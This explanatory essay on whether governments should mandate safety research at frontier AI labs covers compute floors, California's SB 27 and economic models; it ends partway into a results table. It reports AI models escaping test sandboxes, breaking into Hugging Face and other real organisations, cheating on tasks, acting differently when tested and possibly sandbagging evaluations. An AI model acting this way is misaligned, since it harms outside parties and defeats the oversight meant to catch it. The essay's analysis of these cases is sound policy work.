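# Government-Mandated Safety Research on Advanced AI and Public Oversight of Private Frontier Laboratories

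## What is safety research on advanced AI, and who does it now?

Safety research on advanced AI is work to discover, measure or reduce the risks of serious harm from AI systems. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems and also do much of the research into their dangers. Governments test some of those systems and pay for some research of their own. Whether governments should also require companies to do such research, or to open it to outside examination, became an active political question in 2026. A related worry is that government officials could learn something important about these systems and keep it from the public.

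### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Nobody has settled where the frontier begins. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or training. The European Union's AI Act instead uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, which *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) adopts as one of two ways for a model to qualify. A regulator can check a numerical threshold fairly easily, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to get more out of the same amount of training. A definition by capability works only once somebody has measured the capability.

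Compute is the processing capacity that developers need to train, test and run models. It accounts for most of AI companies' spending, according to an Epoch AI analysis that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites. Training produces a model's weights, the long list of numbers that determines how the model responds, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before or without public release. Developers now use their models to write code, generate training data and run experiments for the next model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count any model that does such work as internally deployed, even if customers can use it too; earlier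 authors counted only systems that a company keeps to itself. Under either definition, internal deployment is hard to oversee because most legal duties begin at release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that governments and the public can see little of what happens before then.

### The main kinds of research

Some researchers measure dangerous capabilities. After Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested whether it could attack a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed every step in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried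 no penalty, so UK AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model would probably have done better with more computation, since its performance was still improving when the runs reached the institute's limit.

Alignment research tries to shape what a model aims at. Developers train models partly by reward. A grader scores each attempt at a task, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the grader checks only whether the model finished, the model can learn to cheat on tasks it cannot finish honestly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes graders that also score how a model went about the task and reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

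Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a pattern of internal activity in one Claude model that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model described itself as the bridge. Researchers hope to find and adjust patterns that matter more, such as one that accompanies deception.

Monitoring means watching models while they work. OpenAI runs software that reads the step-by-step reasoning its models write out and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour. In July 2026, some of its models broke into another company's systems during evaluations (described below). OpenAI was not running its monitors on those evaluations, but it later tested its current monitor on the records and reported that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

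Security research aims to prevent the theft of model weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that developing the ability to protect even some weights from a hostile state could take years, because a company has to guard a model while large numbers of untrusted users query it. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that US defence and intelligence agencies agree on security guidelines with outside experts and test them in a government facility.

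Safety research overlaps with capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers research to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It also describes doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A company that makes its agents more reliable is therefore both doing safety research and improving its product.

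### The events of 2026

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Testers at UK AISI had estimated in November 2025 that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months, and by February they had cut that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then improved faster than even the revised estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. President Trump had rescinded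 his predecessor's order on safety evaluations on his first day in office, but fifteen months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, his White House was preparing to vet new models before release.

In July two companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. In the first case, OpenAI was testing several models, and a research model it never meant to release did most of the damage. The models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to the test, and obtained credentials and some private data. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion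 days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security alarm in early July did not grasp its significance.

Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In the worst, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents mainly to a faulty set-up, in which the models were told they had no internet access but did have it. This explains how the models reached real systems, but explains less well why Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. A newer model stopped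 at that point, though Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into three cases. UK AISI, a government tester, also reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

On 28 July, between the two companies' disclosures, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later, and Simon Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that no company or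 country could easily slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The full text, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not call for an immediate pause.

The signatories did not necessarily agree on much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked reaction to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines wanted the developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. IFP, which later assessed the argument, found good evidence that AI is doing a growing share of AI research, but weaker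 evidence on how much this would speed up progress and how dangerous it would be.

### Who does the work, and what only the companies have

The signatories work at the companies, which hold much of the evidence and do a large share of safety research. These companies have begun to hand parts of that research to their own models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a Claude-based agent to study weak-to-strong supervision, a technique for supervising future models that are more capable than their overseers. IFP describes an Anthropic project on an open safety problem in which the company's models improved performance by 97 per cent and two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent, with five to seven days each.

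Universities also do safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes researchers from Harvard, Oxford, Berkeley and Tsinghua among its contributors. Non-profit organisations such as METR and Redwood Research examine the companies' models and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Government institutes do similar work. UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, have both probed non-public versions of safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Governments also bring knowledge that companies lack. For example, the US nuclear security agency evaluates Anthropic's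 models for nuclear and radiological risks, as CSET notes.

In these cases, though, the company decided to let the outsiders in. Only the company holds its unreleased models, and customers would never have seen the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The company also holds the internal logs. Two of the three organisations that Claude models entered had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not managed to reach the third. Those cases might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not searched its records. The largest developers also have far more compute than a university or a non-profit, which matters when a model's measured ability depends on how much compute the tester can use. Charnock and colleagues list other information that developers could disclose about their internal models, including how long the models work without human direction and what share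 of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

### Research, testing and disclosure

Demands for the government to act on all this tend to treat three different duties as one. Congressman Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*, cited the July incidents and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI", a phrase that could cover any of the three. To see how much they differ, suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, uses it to write research code, and plans to sell it in three months. Staff have noticed that Heron behaves better when its written reasoning shows that it has recognised a test.

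A research mandate, a legal duty to carry out or pay for safety research, would require the company to investigate. It might study why Heron behaves differently when tested, and whether further training removes the difference or only hides it. Even diligent research could fail to answer these questions, and the mandate alone would not delay the sale.

A duty to pass a test would bar the company from selling Heron unless the model stayed within some limit, such as a cap on how much of a simulated cyberattack it could complete. The company could meet this duty without understanding the model. If Heron can detect that it is being tested, passing may be weak evidence that it will stay within the limit once sold.

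If the law required only disclosure, the company would have to tell the public or a regulator what it knows. It could comply by reporting that Heron seems to behave better when it is being tested and that nobody has looked into why.

Duties to test models, research their safety and disclose the findings are each weak without the others. Good tests depend on good research, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls AI evaluation an immature field in which models' awareness of tests already erodes trust in some results. Research helps others only if the company shares it, and companies can't disclose risks that nobody has studied.

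Actual policies often combine these approaches or impose no duty at all. The US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government review of new models before release, and it states that it creates no licensing requirement (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). California's law SB 53 combines disclosure with some duty to investigate, since it requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and to submit quarterly summaries. IFP's version of pacing is closer to paying for research. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and compute from the riskiest work to safety research or to broadening the use of existing models.

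## Would companies do enough safety research without being required to?

Frontier developers already do a good deal of safety research that no law requires. A mandate is worth imposing only if companies would otherwise do much less than the public needs. Economists have standard reasons to expect this, although the companies have some good counterarguments.

### Why a company might stop short

Suppose researchers at one company discover how to tell when a model is concealing something. Once they publish the method, every rival can use it, and the company that paid for the work earns nothing from their use. Economists call something a public good, as with a stable climate, when one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can shut others out. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety because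 each company bears the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Companies may also do less research themselves in the hope of using what others find.

The company could keep its safety method secret. Rivals would then get no free help, but their models would stay less safe, and those models affect the public too.

The problem is worse because exploratory safety research is mostly an upfront expense, which is the same whether a company has a million customers or a billion. A monopolist could spread that expense over the whole market, while a company with a fifth of the market has only a fifth of the sales to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that we should strongly suspect companies do too little of this research. Trout works for a company that insures AI products and so has a professional interest in the remedy the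 article proposes, but the economic reasoning behind its conclusion is older and comes from other industries.

AI can also harm people who never bought the product. A customer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files can switch to another company. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the damage came from OpenAI's own tests, not from a product Hugging Face had chosen to use. As with pollution, customers rarely pay extra to protect strangers, so a company that looks only at its revenue will spend too little on protecting them.

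Companies also face pressure to release first. Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or finished them only after releasing the model. The leaders of these companies have said advanced AI could transform or endanger civilisation. If they believe this, they see coming second as a serious loss.

Economic theory does not always predict that companies will spend too little on safety. In some models Trout reviews, companies with nearly identical products spend too much on it because each is trying to win the others' customers. Findings conflict on whether competition reduces pollution control.

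### A study worth 50 that nobody funds

Suppose a safety study costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five developers and $30 million to everyone else, for a total of $50 million. No developer would fund it alone, because it would be spending $10 million to gain $4 million.

A joint venture looks like the obvious answer. If all five share the cost, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead. But suppose the results become public, so that a developer gets its 4 whether or not it paid. What each developer gains then depends on how many others pay:

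| Developers paying | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 4 |
| 1 | 10.00 | −6.00 | 4 |

If a developer expects the other four to go ahead with the study, it gains 4 by staying out and only 2 by joining. If two developers stay out, the study is still worthwhile for the remaining three. None of those three would leave, because the other two would then cancel the study and the one that left would get nothing. But every developer would prefer to be one of the two that pay nothing, so each may wait for the others to commit and the study may never start.

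The five developers could agree that none of them pays unless all of them do. A developer would then gain nothing by refusing, so all five should sign. The agreement is weak, though, because the other four could still gain 1.5 each by going ahead if one refused, and that developer would know this.

Free-riding would also stop if the members could keep the results to themselves. All five would then want to join, although the public would lose whatever part of its 30 depended on publication. If one developer were large enough to gain 12 from the study instead of 4, it would pay for the whole study and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. They suggest that powerful states might play this role in AI safety.

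If the study costs 25, the five developers' combined gain of 20 no longer covers it, so even a joint venture with no free-riders would turn it down, though the study is worth twice what it costs. In this example, cooperation among the developers can fund any study that costs less than 20. If a study costs between 20 and 50, somebody has to pay on behalf of the outsiders, usually a government or a philanthropist. It is hard to know how much real safety research falls in that range, because the outsiders' gain of 30 represents benefits like a lower chance of a disaster that has never happened.

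Developers do cooperate to some extent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that runs a fund for independent safety research and an information-sharing arrangement. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, wants developers to go further, for instance by pooling compute for safety work or building shared models for testing. One obstacle is antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to do. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead points out that even a poorly founded fear of prosecution can deter companies. Clearer rules would make joint ventures easier, but they would not give anyone a reason to pay for the study that costs 25.

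### When rivals would hold back anyway

The example leaves out the effect of delay. Suppose that taking part in the study delays a developer's next release and costs it 3 in lost business. Its gain of 2 becomes a loss of 1. If all five developers delayed together, none would overtake the others and they would avoid most of the lost business, so the incentive to take part depends largely on whether rivals can coordinate a delay.

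Competing companies can sometimes slow down for safety without a government requiring it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that each choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but self-interest alone leads them to slow down if it is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist because each company does what it expects the other to do.

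Two evenly matched companies do better slowing down together than racing when the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Here α is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed. With illustrative values of 0.10 for α, 0.06 for β and one half for g, the threshold is 0.02, or about a 2 per cent chance of disaster a year. Two companies could both be above the threshold and still race, because neither wants to be the only one to slow down.

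Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal capabilities for a while, since a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is a reason to favor disclosure of internal models even if nobody outside the industry reads the disclosures.

The model is less reassuring about safety research itself. It assumes that safety progress arrives at a fixed rate from outside the companies, so they never decide how much to spend on it. They also count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. The prospect of losing those profits can make a company cautious about speed but still give it little reason to pay for research that mainly protects other people.

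### How much they do now

The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute. The estimate covers a single week, 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic published it with figures on how far AI automates its research and how well staff oversee its agents. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such numbers.

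The 6 per cent figure is rough. As *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* explains, it relies on best-effort labels, and Anthropic says in the filing for its share offering that it plans compute as a single pool, not by individual workload. A company that labels its own work may also count too much of it as safety research. But safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a company could employ many safety researchers and still report a small share. Anthropic made this point itself, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Counting staff or salaries would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to decide who counts as a safety researcher.

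A small share can also be a lot of money. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and based on the filing's figures, paying customers accounted for well under half of its compute spending. If most of the rest went to research and the 6 per cent share held all quarter, safety research used roughly $200 million of compute in three months.

Counts of papers give a lower share. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. The estimate relies on a 2022 study and an online almanac consulted in early 2024, so it is old for this field. It covers researchers everywhere, not just at frontier developers, and it misses research that companies don't publish. It also counts a short note the same as a year of work by a large team.

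In July 2023 OpenAI pledged far more than 6 per cent. It said it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, to superintelligence alignment, which means keeping AI systems much cleverer than people to the aims their developers intend. The pledge didn't cover compute OpenAI acquired later, so the pledged share of its total would shrink as it bought more. Anthropic's spending on compute quadrupled between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If OpenAI's compute had grown that fast after the pledge, the pledged amount would have been 5 per cent of its total within a year.

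OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work well before the four years were up. Trout treats this as evidence that competition crowds out long-term safety research. It is a bad sign, but it doesn't show how much of the promised compute the team had used by then, or how much similar work continued elsewhere in the company. For outsiders to check the pledge, OpenAI would have had to publish a baseline and report regularly on what the team received.

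More recent commitments are vaguer about resources. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in which they promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have auditors assess their controls. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

### Should it be a third?

The best-known target is much higher than any of these figures. In October 2023, a week before the first international AI safety summit, a group of prominent researchers called in a paper for major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The group included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, Insurance Journal reported. Stuart Russell, another member of the group, complained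 that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies. Some companies objected to the prospect of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. The paper still included the one-third figure when *Science* published it in May 2024.

Bengio and colleagues briefly argue that the stakes justify the fraction and that it would be comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. The amounts would be comparable only if capability research also took about a third of the budget. If it took the other two-thirds, safety would get half as much. They do not estimate what the extra money would achieve or explain why a third is better than a fifth or a half.

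Their definition of safety is also broad. It includes making models honest and robust, reducing bias, representing the values of many populations and testing for dangerous capabilities. Companies would do some of this anyway to improve their products. A company could move closer to the one-third target by relabelling existing work, and one that spent 6 per cent of its research compute on a narrower list might not be as far from the target as it looks.

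A better argument for a particular share would be based on how much risk the next dollar removes and what else that dollar could have bought. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, attempts an argument of this kind. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn by studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Under these assumptions, doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 per cent makes learning about a fifth faster. Raising it from 5 per cent to a third would make learning about 80 per cent faster, but would use nearly seven times as much compute.

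That could still be worthwhile if the risk is large enough. Gan's main scenario starts from a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then caps customers' loss of service during the dangerous period at 11.5 per cent. Within that cap, customers could give up enough compute to raise safety's share to nearly 15 per cent, and scheduling more of the safety work early cuts the risk to 51 per cent. Starting from a 25 per cent risk, the same approach cuts it to 14 per cent. These results depend on the assumed risks and on how much inconvenience a regulator would accept, so they do not show that 15 per cent is the right share. The *Science* paper does not show that a third is right either.

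I read the one-third call as a strong statement that the share should go up. Many specialists agree. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Trout cites, 70 per cent said safety research should have more or much more priority. A law that set a minimum share of compute would need another justification for its number.

### What markets pay for

Companies may have stronger motives to do safety research than the argument so far suggests, because customers pay for some kinds of safety. Models that state falsehoods with confidence are hard to sell to banks or hospitals, so a company that solved this problem would have a large advantage, and Trout expects competition to produce plenty of research on it. Companies have also extensively refined the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, because it makes models both easier to control and more useful. Monitoring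 software that stops an agent from wrecking a customer's files should find buyers too.

Companies also accept some disadvantages for the sake of safety. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, and says in its share-offering documents that it has delayed other releases so that safety measures could keep up. Developers publish research that rivals can use, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing accounts of their July incidents. Publishing can help a company recruit researchers and win the trust of customers and officials. But those benefits give companies a reason to favour results that look impressive or reassuring, and a company can stop publishing whenever it likes.

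Liability should make companies care about outsiders as well, since victims can sue. It works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Imagine a company worth $50 billion with a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $500 million, so it would not spend $1 billion on research that removed the danger. In 2025 Trout judged that the largest listed technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim, while many AI start-ups plausibly could not. Even so, Trout thinks the race for market share distorts their choices more than the limit on what they could pay does.

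AI companies partly share a reputation, because a disaster at one would damage trust in the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant operators realised that a careless competitor could ruin them all, and they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the operators created it only after the accident, even though they already had liability insurance, and a federal regulator that could revoke licences backed it. An insurer jointly owned by AI developers might achieve something similar before an accident, but Trout thinks governments would probably have to require the insurance.

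Companies have the least financial incentive to research rare disasters and models that do not yet exist. A company gains little from preventing an accident that probably would not have happened, and its customers cannot tell whether it has reduced the risk. When the survey question included unfair or biased decisions among its examples of safety research, fewer respondents said "much more", which Trout interprets as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. This is weak evidence, since the survey measured researchers' opinions rather than companies' spending.

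Companies' incentives support the same conclusion, though. The maker of Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, has good reason to fix errors that its customers notice. It has much less reason to find out why Heron behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, especially if the answer might delay the sale. Entirely new ways of building AI, designed from the start so that engineers can prove a system stays within limits, are even harder to fund because they might take years and rivals could copy them. Trout doubts that even insurers would fund them while they have no bearing on existing products, so public grants are the more likely source of money.

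## How could a law oblige companies to do safety research?

A legislature that wants companies to do more safety research must require something an official can check. It could require companies to devote a set share of their spending or compute to safety research. It could list questions that a company must answer before or after it releases a model. It could also leave the research to others, by charging companies a levy that pays outside researchers or by making them buy insurance from a pool that funds research. Companies could get around any of these rules, some of which have been tried in other industries.

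### A share of spending

Under a spending rule, the company chooses the research and an auditor checks its accounts. The call for companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety would become a rule of this kind if a legislature adopted it. An auditor can easily confirm that the company spent the money, but judging what it was for is hard because so much safety work also improves the product. A company that owns its data centres also sets the price it charges its own safety team for compute, so it can report higher safety spending by raising that price, even if it runs no new experiments.

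Suppose the law requires a company to spend at least 25 units on safety research, and it already spends 10. If it relabels 8 units of capability work as safety research, perhaps tests of a training method that happens to make models easier to correct, it needs only 7 more to comply. The auditor accepts the reported 25, but only the 7 are additional, meaning that they would not have happened without the law. The public gains nothing from the 8 relabelled units. The law does protect the original 10, because the company can no longer cut them in a bad year.

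One remedy is to reward increases in spending instead of totals. In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25 per cent tax credit for AI security research, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). A company would qualify only if it spent more than in the previous year and published its findings. A company that raised its spending from 100 to 101 would collect about 25 if the credit covered all qualifying spending, but only 0.25 if it covered just the increase. Under either version, a company could relabel existing work as security research to show an increase, and a company that expected the rule would have a reason to spend less the year before. A credit also wouldn't oblige companies to do the research, since they could decline it.

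### A share of compute

A law could require companies to use a set share of their compute for safety research, since compute is easier to meter than money. The AI Futures Project proposed such a mandate in August 2026, about a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. *How to pace the US frontier* would require a frontier developer to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. The developer could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to non-profit safety groups.

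The proposal is mainly a way to slow capability progress, and the group offers direct limits on capability growth as alternatives. The group is confident that strong measures should apply by the time a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Members' median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030.

The customer floor restricts capability research without anyone having to sort one kind of research from another. A company could try to get around it by having a customer generate training data and sell it back, or by training new models on records of customers' conversations. The proposal would bar both. Auditors inside the company, with access like that of trusted employees, would check that the compute was used as the company said. The government would also measure the capabilities of unreleased models and adjust the percentages if progress was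 too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on those measurements, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the test tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

The safety floor would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on disguised capability work. The government would raise it towards 25 per cent once the published research seemed to be advancing safety without advancing capabilities too much. The group wants a pilot of 5 to 20 per cent immediately.

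The first step would add little research at some companies. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6 per cent of its research compute. If research uses about 70 per cent of its total compute, safety takes roughly 4 per cent of the total. A 5 per cent floor would therefore require slightly more than Anthropic already does, and the duty to publish would be the larger change.

### Publication instead of a definition

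A normal statute would define safety research and require inspectors to apply the definition. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle with this, because the company knows far more than they do and most projects mix safety with capability. It proposes that regulators instead check whether the company has published its code and results, which anyone can verify. A company that used the compute reserved for safety on capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The same spillovers that discourage safety research would therefore discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research.

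This deterrent weakens once the floor forces a company to use the compute for published work, because the company can no longer save the compute or use it in secret and only has to choose among projects it will publish. Suppose a project that makes training more efficient is worth three times as much to the company as a study of deception, even after rivals copy it. The company will choose the efficiency project, and if every developer does the same, the floor produces a shared pool of capability research. The low starting floor limits the damage, but before raising it somebody has to judge how much of the published work is really about safety. Publication was meant to avoid that judgement, although it is easier to make about a year's public output than about each job on a company's computers, and outside scientists can contribute to it.

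Publication also makes some of the research less useful. The imaginary model Heron, for example, behaves better when it recognises a test. The best way to find out why might be to repeat parts of its training with small changes, but publishing those experiments would show competitors how the company trains its models. The company would probably use an older, smaller model instead, and the answer might not hold for Heron.

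As a compromise, the group would require companies to publish all results and most code, with pre-approved exceptions for things like code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions, and the auditors would make sure that any capability gains were still published. Each exception makes it easier to study the models that matter but harder to catch capability work disguised as safety research. The group considers another version competitive with its own, in which auditors verify unpublished safety research directly and estimate how much the company's products would gain from it. That version would keep the research relevant, but the law would again need a definition of safety research.

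### California's bill

A version of the compute floor reached a legislature within months. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) on 7 December 2026. From July 2027, the bill would let the state's Office of Emergency Services set a minimum amount of compute for safety. It would also cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and development, and require them to publish how they divide their compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, strongly support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but list several ways around it.

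The bill counts computing operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. A company with several kinds of chip could pick the method and assign the chips so that its research share looked small. It could also use this freedom to make its safety share look large enough to meet a minimum. Until October 2028, nobody independent would have to verify the published figures, and the regulator would have no power to audit them. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill leaves blank, whichever is greater, but they would deter little if nobody could establish that a violation took place.

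Supporters back the bill partly because they think time is short. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses it in *RTFB* but would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

### Who should give up the compute?

A company that has to do more safety research must take the compute from its customers or from its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by Li Gan, models this choice. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), uses "safety floor" for a rule that takes compute from customers but not from capability research. The AI Futures Project's paired floors do nearly the opposite, since they protect customers' compute and take from capability research.

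Gan divides a company's compute into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers, with x + s + i = 1. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent. Total compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can do all of a company's software engineering, to 1, when it beats the top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. Three equations drive the model, in its baseline form:

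- Capability grows at the rate φ(F) × √(xK).
- Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate σ × (½ + ½√(s/0.05)).
- The danger per month is [h(F) + k(F) × the rate of capability growth] × e^(−S).

φ(F) makes research ten times faster by the end, because better models do better research. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows research by about 29 per cent at a given date and capability, and delays the finish by 4.1 months. In the second equation, σ is the rate at which safety knowledge grows at full speed, and the first ½ is the part that needs no dedicated compute. Safety knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion.

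The danger has two parts. The first, h, builds up each month that a company has a model of a given capability, because the model has more chances to cause harm. The second, k, is added with each increase in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Adding up both parts over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe, here a permanent loss of human control, is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 per cent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving H lowers that probability by only a third, to 50 per cent.

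A regulator chooses the shares that minimise this probability without reducing the value of customers' services by more than a set limit or delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months. Gan values services by the square root of customers' compute multiplied by model quality, so each further cut in compute lowers that value by more than the last.

The first of Gan's four propositions compares how taking compute from capability research and taking it from customers affect danger. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability level arrives, but also lengthens exposure at each level. With the baseline numbers, the extra time for safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, and a unit taken from research cuts danger by 25 per cent more than a unit taken from customers. If safety research were less than about 16 per cent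 as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from customers would cut danger more.

The second proposition also includes the loss to customers. Slowing capability research delays the finished system, which is worth more to customers if the compute that research no longer needs can go straight to them. In the baseline, taking safety compute from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research if customers can use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after the system is finished; otherwise, taking it from capability research causes the smaller loss.

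According to the third, this threshold tends to rise as the regulator accepts a larger loss of services, because customers then have less compute left and losing each further unit hurts them more. Above a budget of about 30 per cent, taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss in the baseline, even if customers could use everything it frees.

The fourth concerns timing. Safety's share should start high relative to customers' share and then fall, unless safety research becomes productive quickly enough to reverse the pattern. Safety knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, and a unit of customers' share is worth more later, when compute is plentiful and models are better.

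With services cut by 11.5 per cent, the calibrated results are:

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
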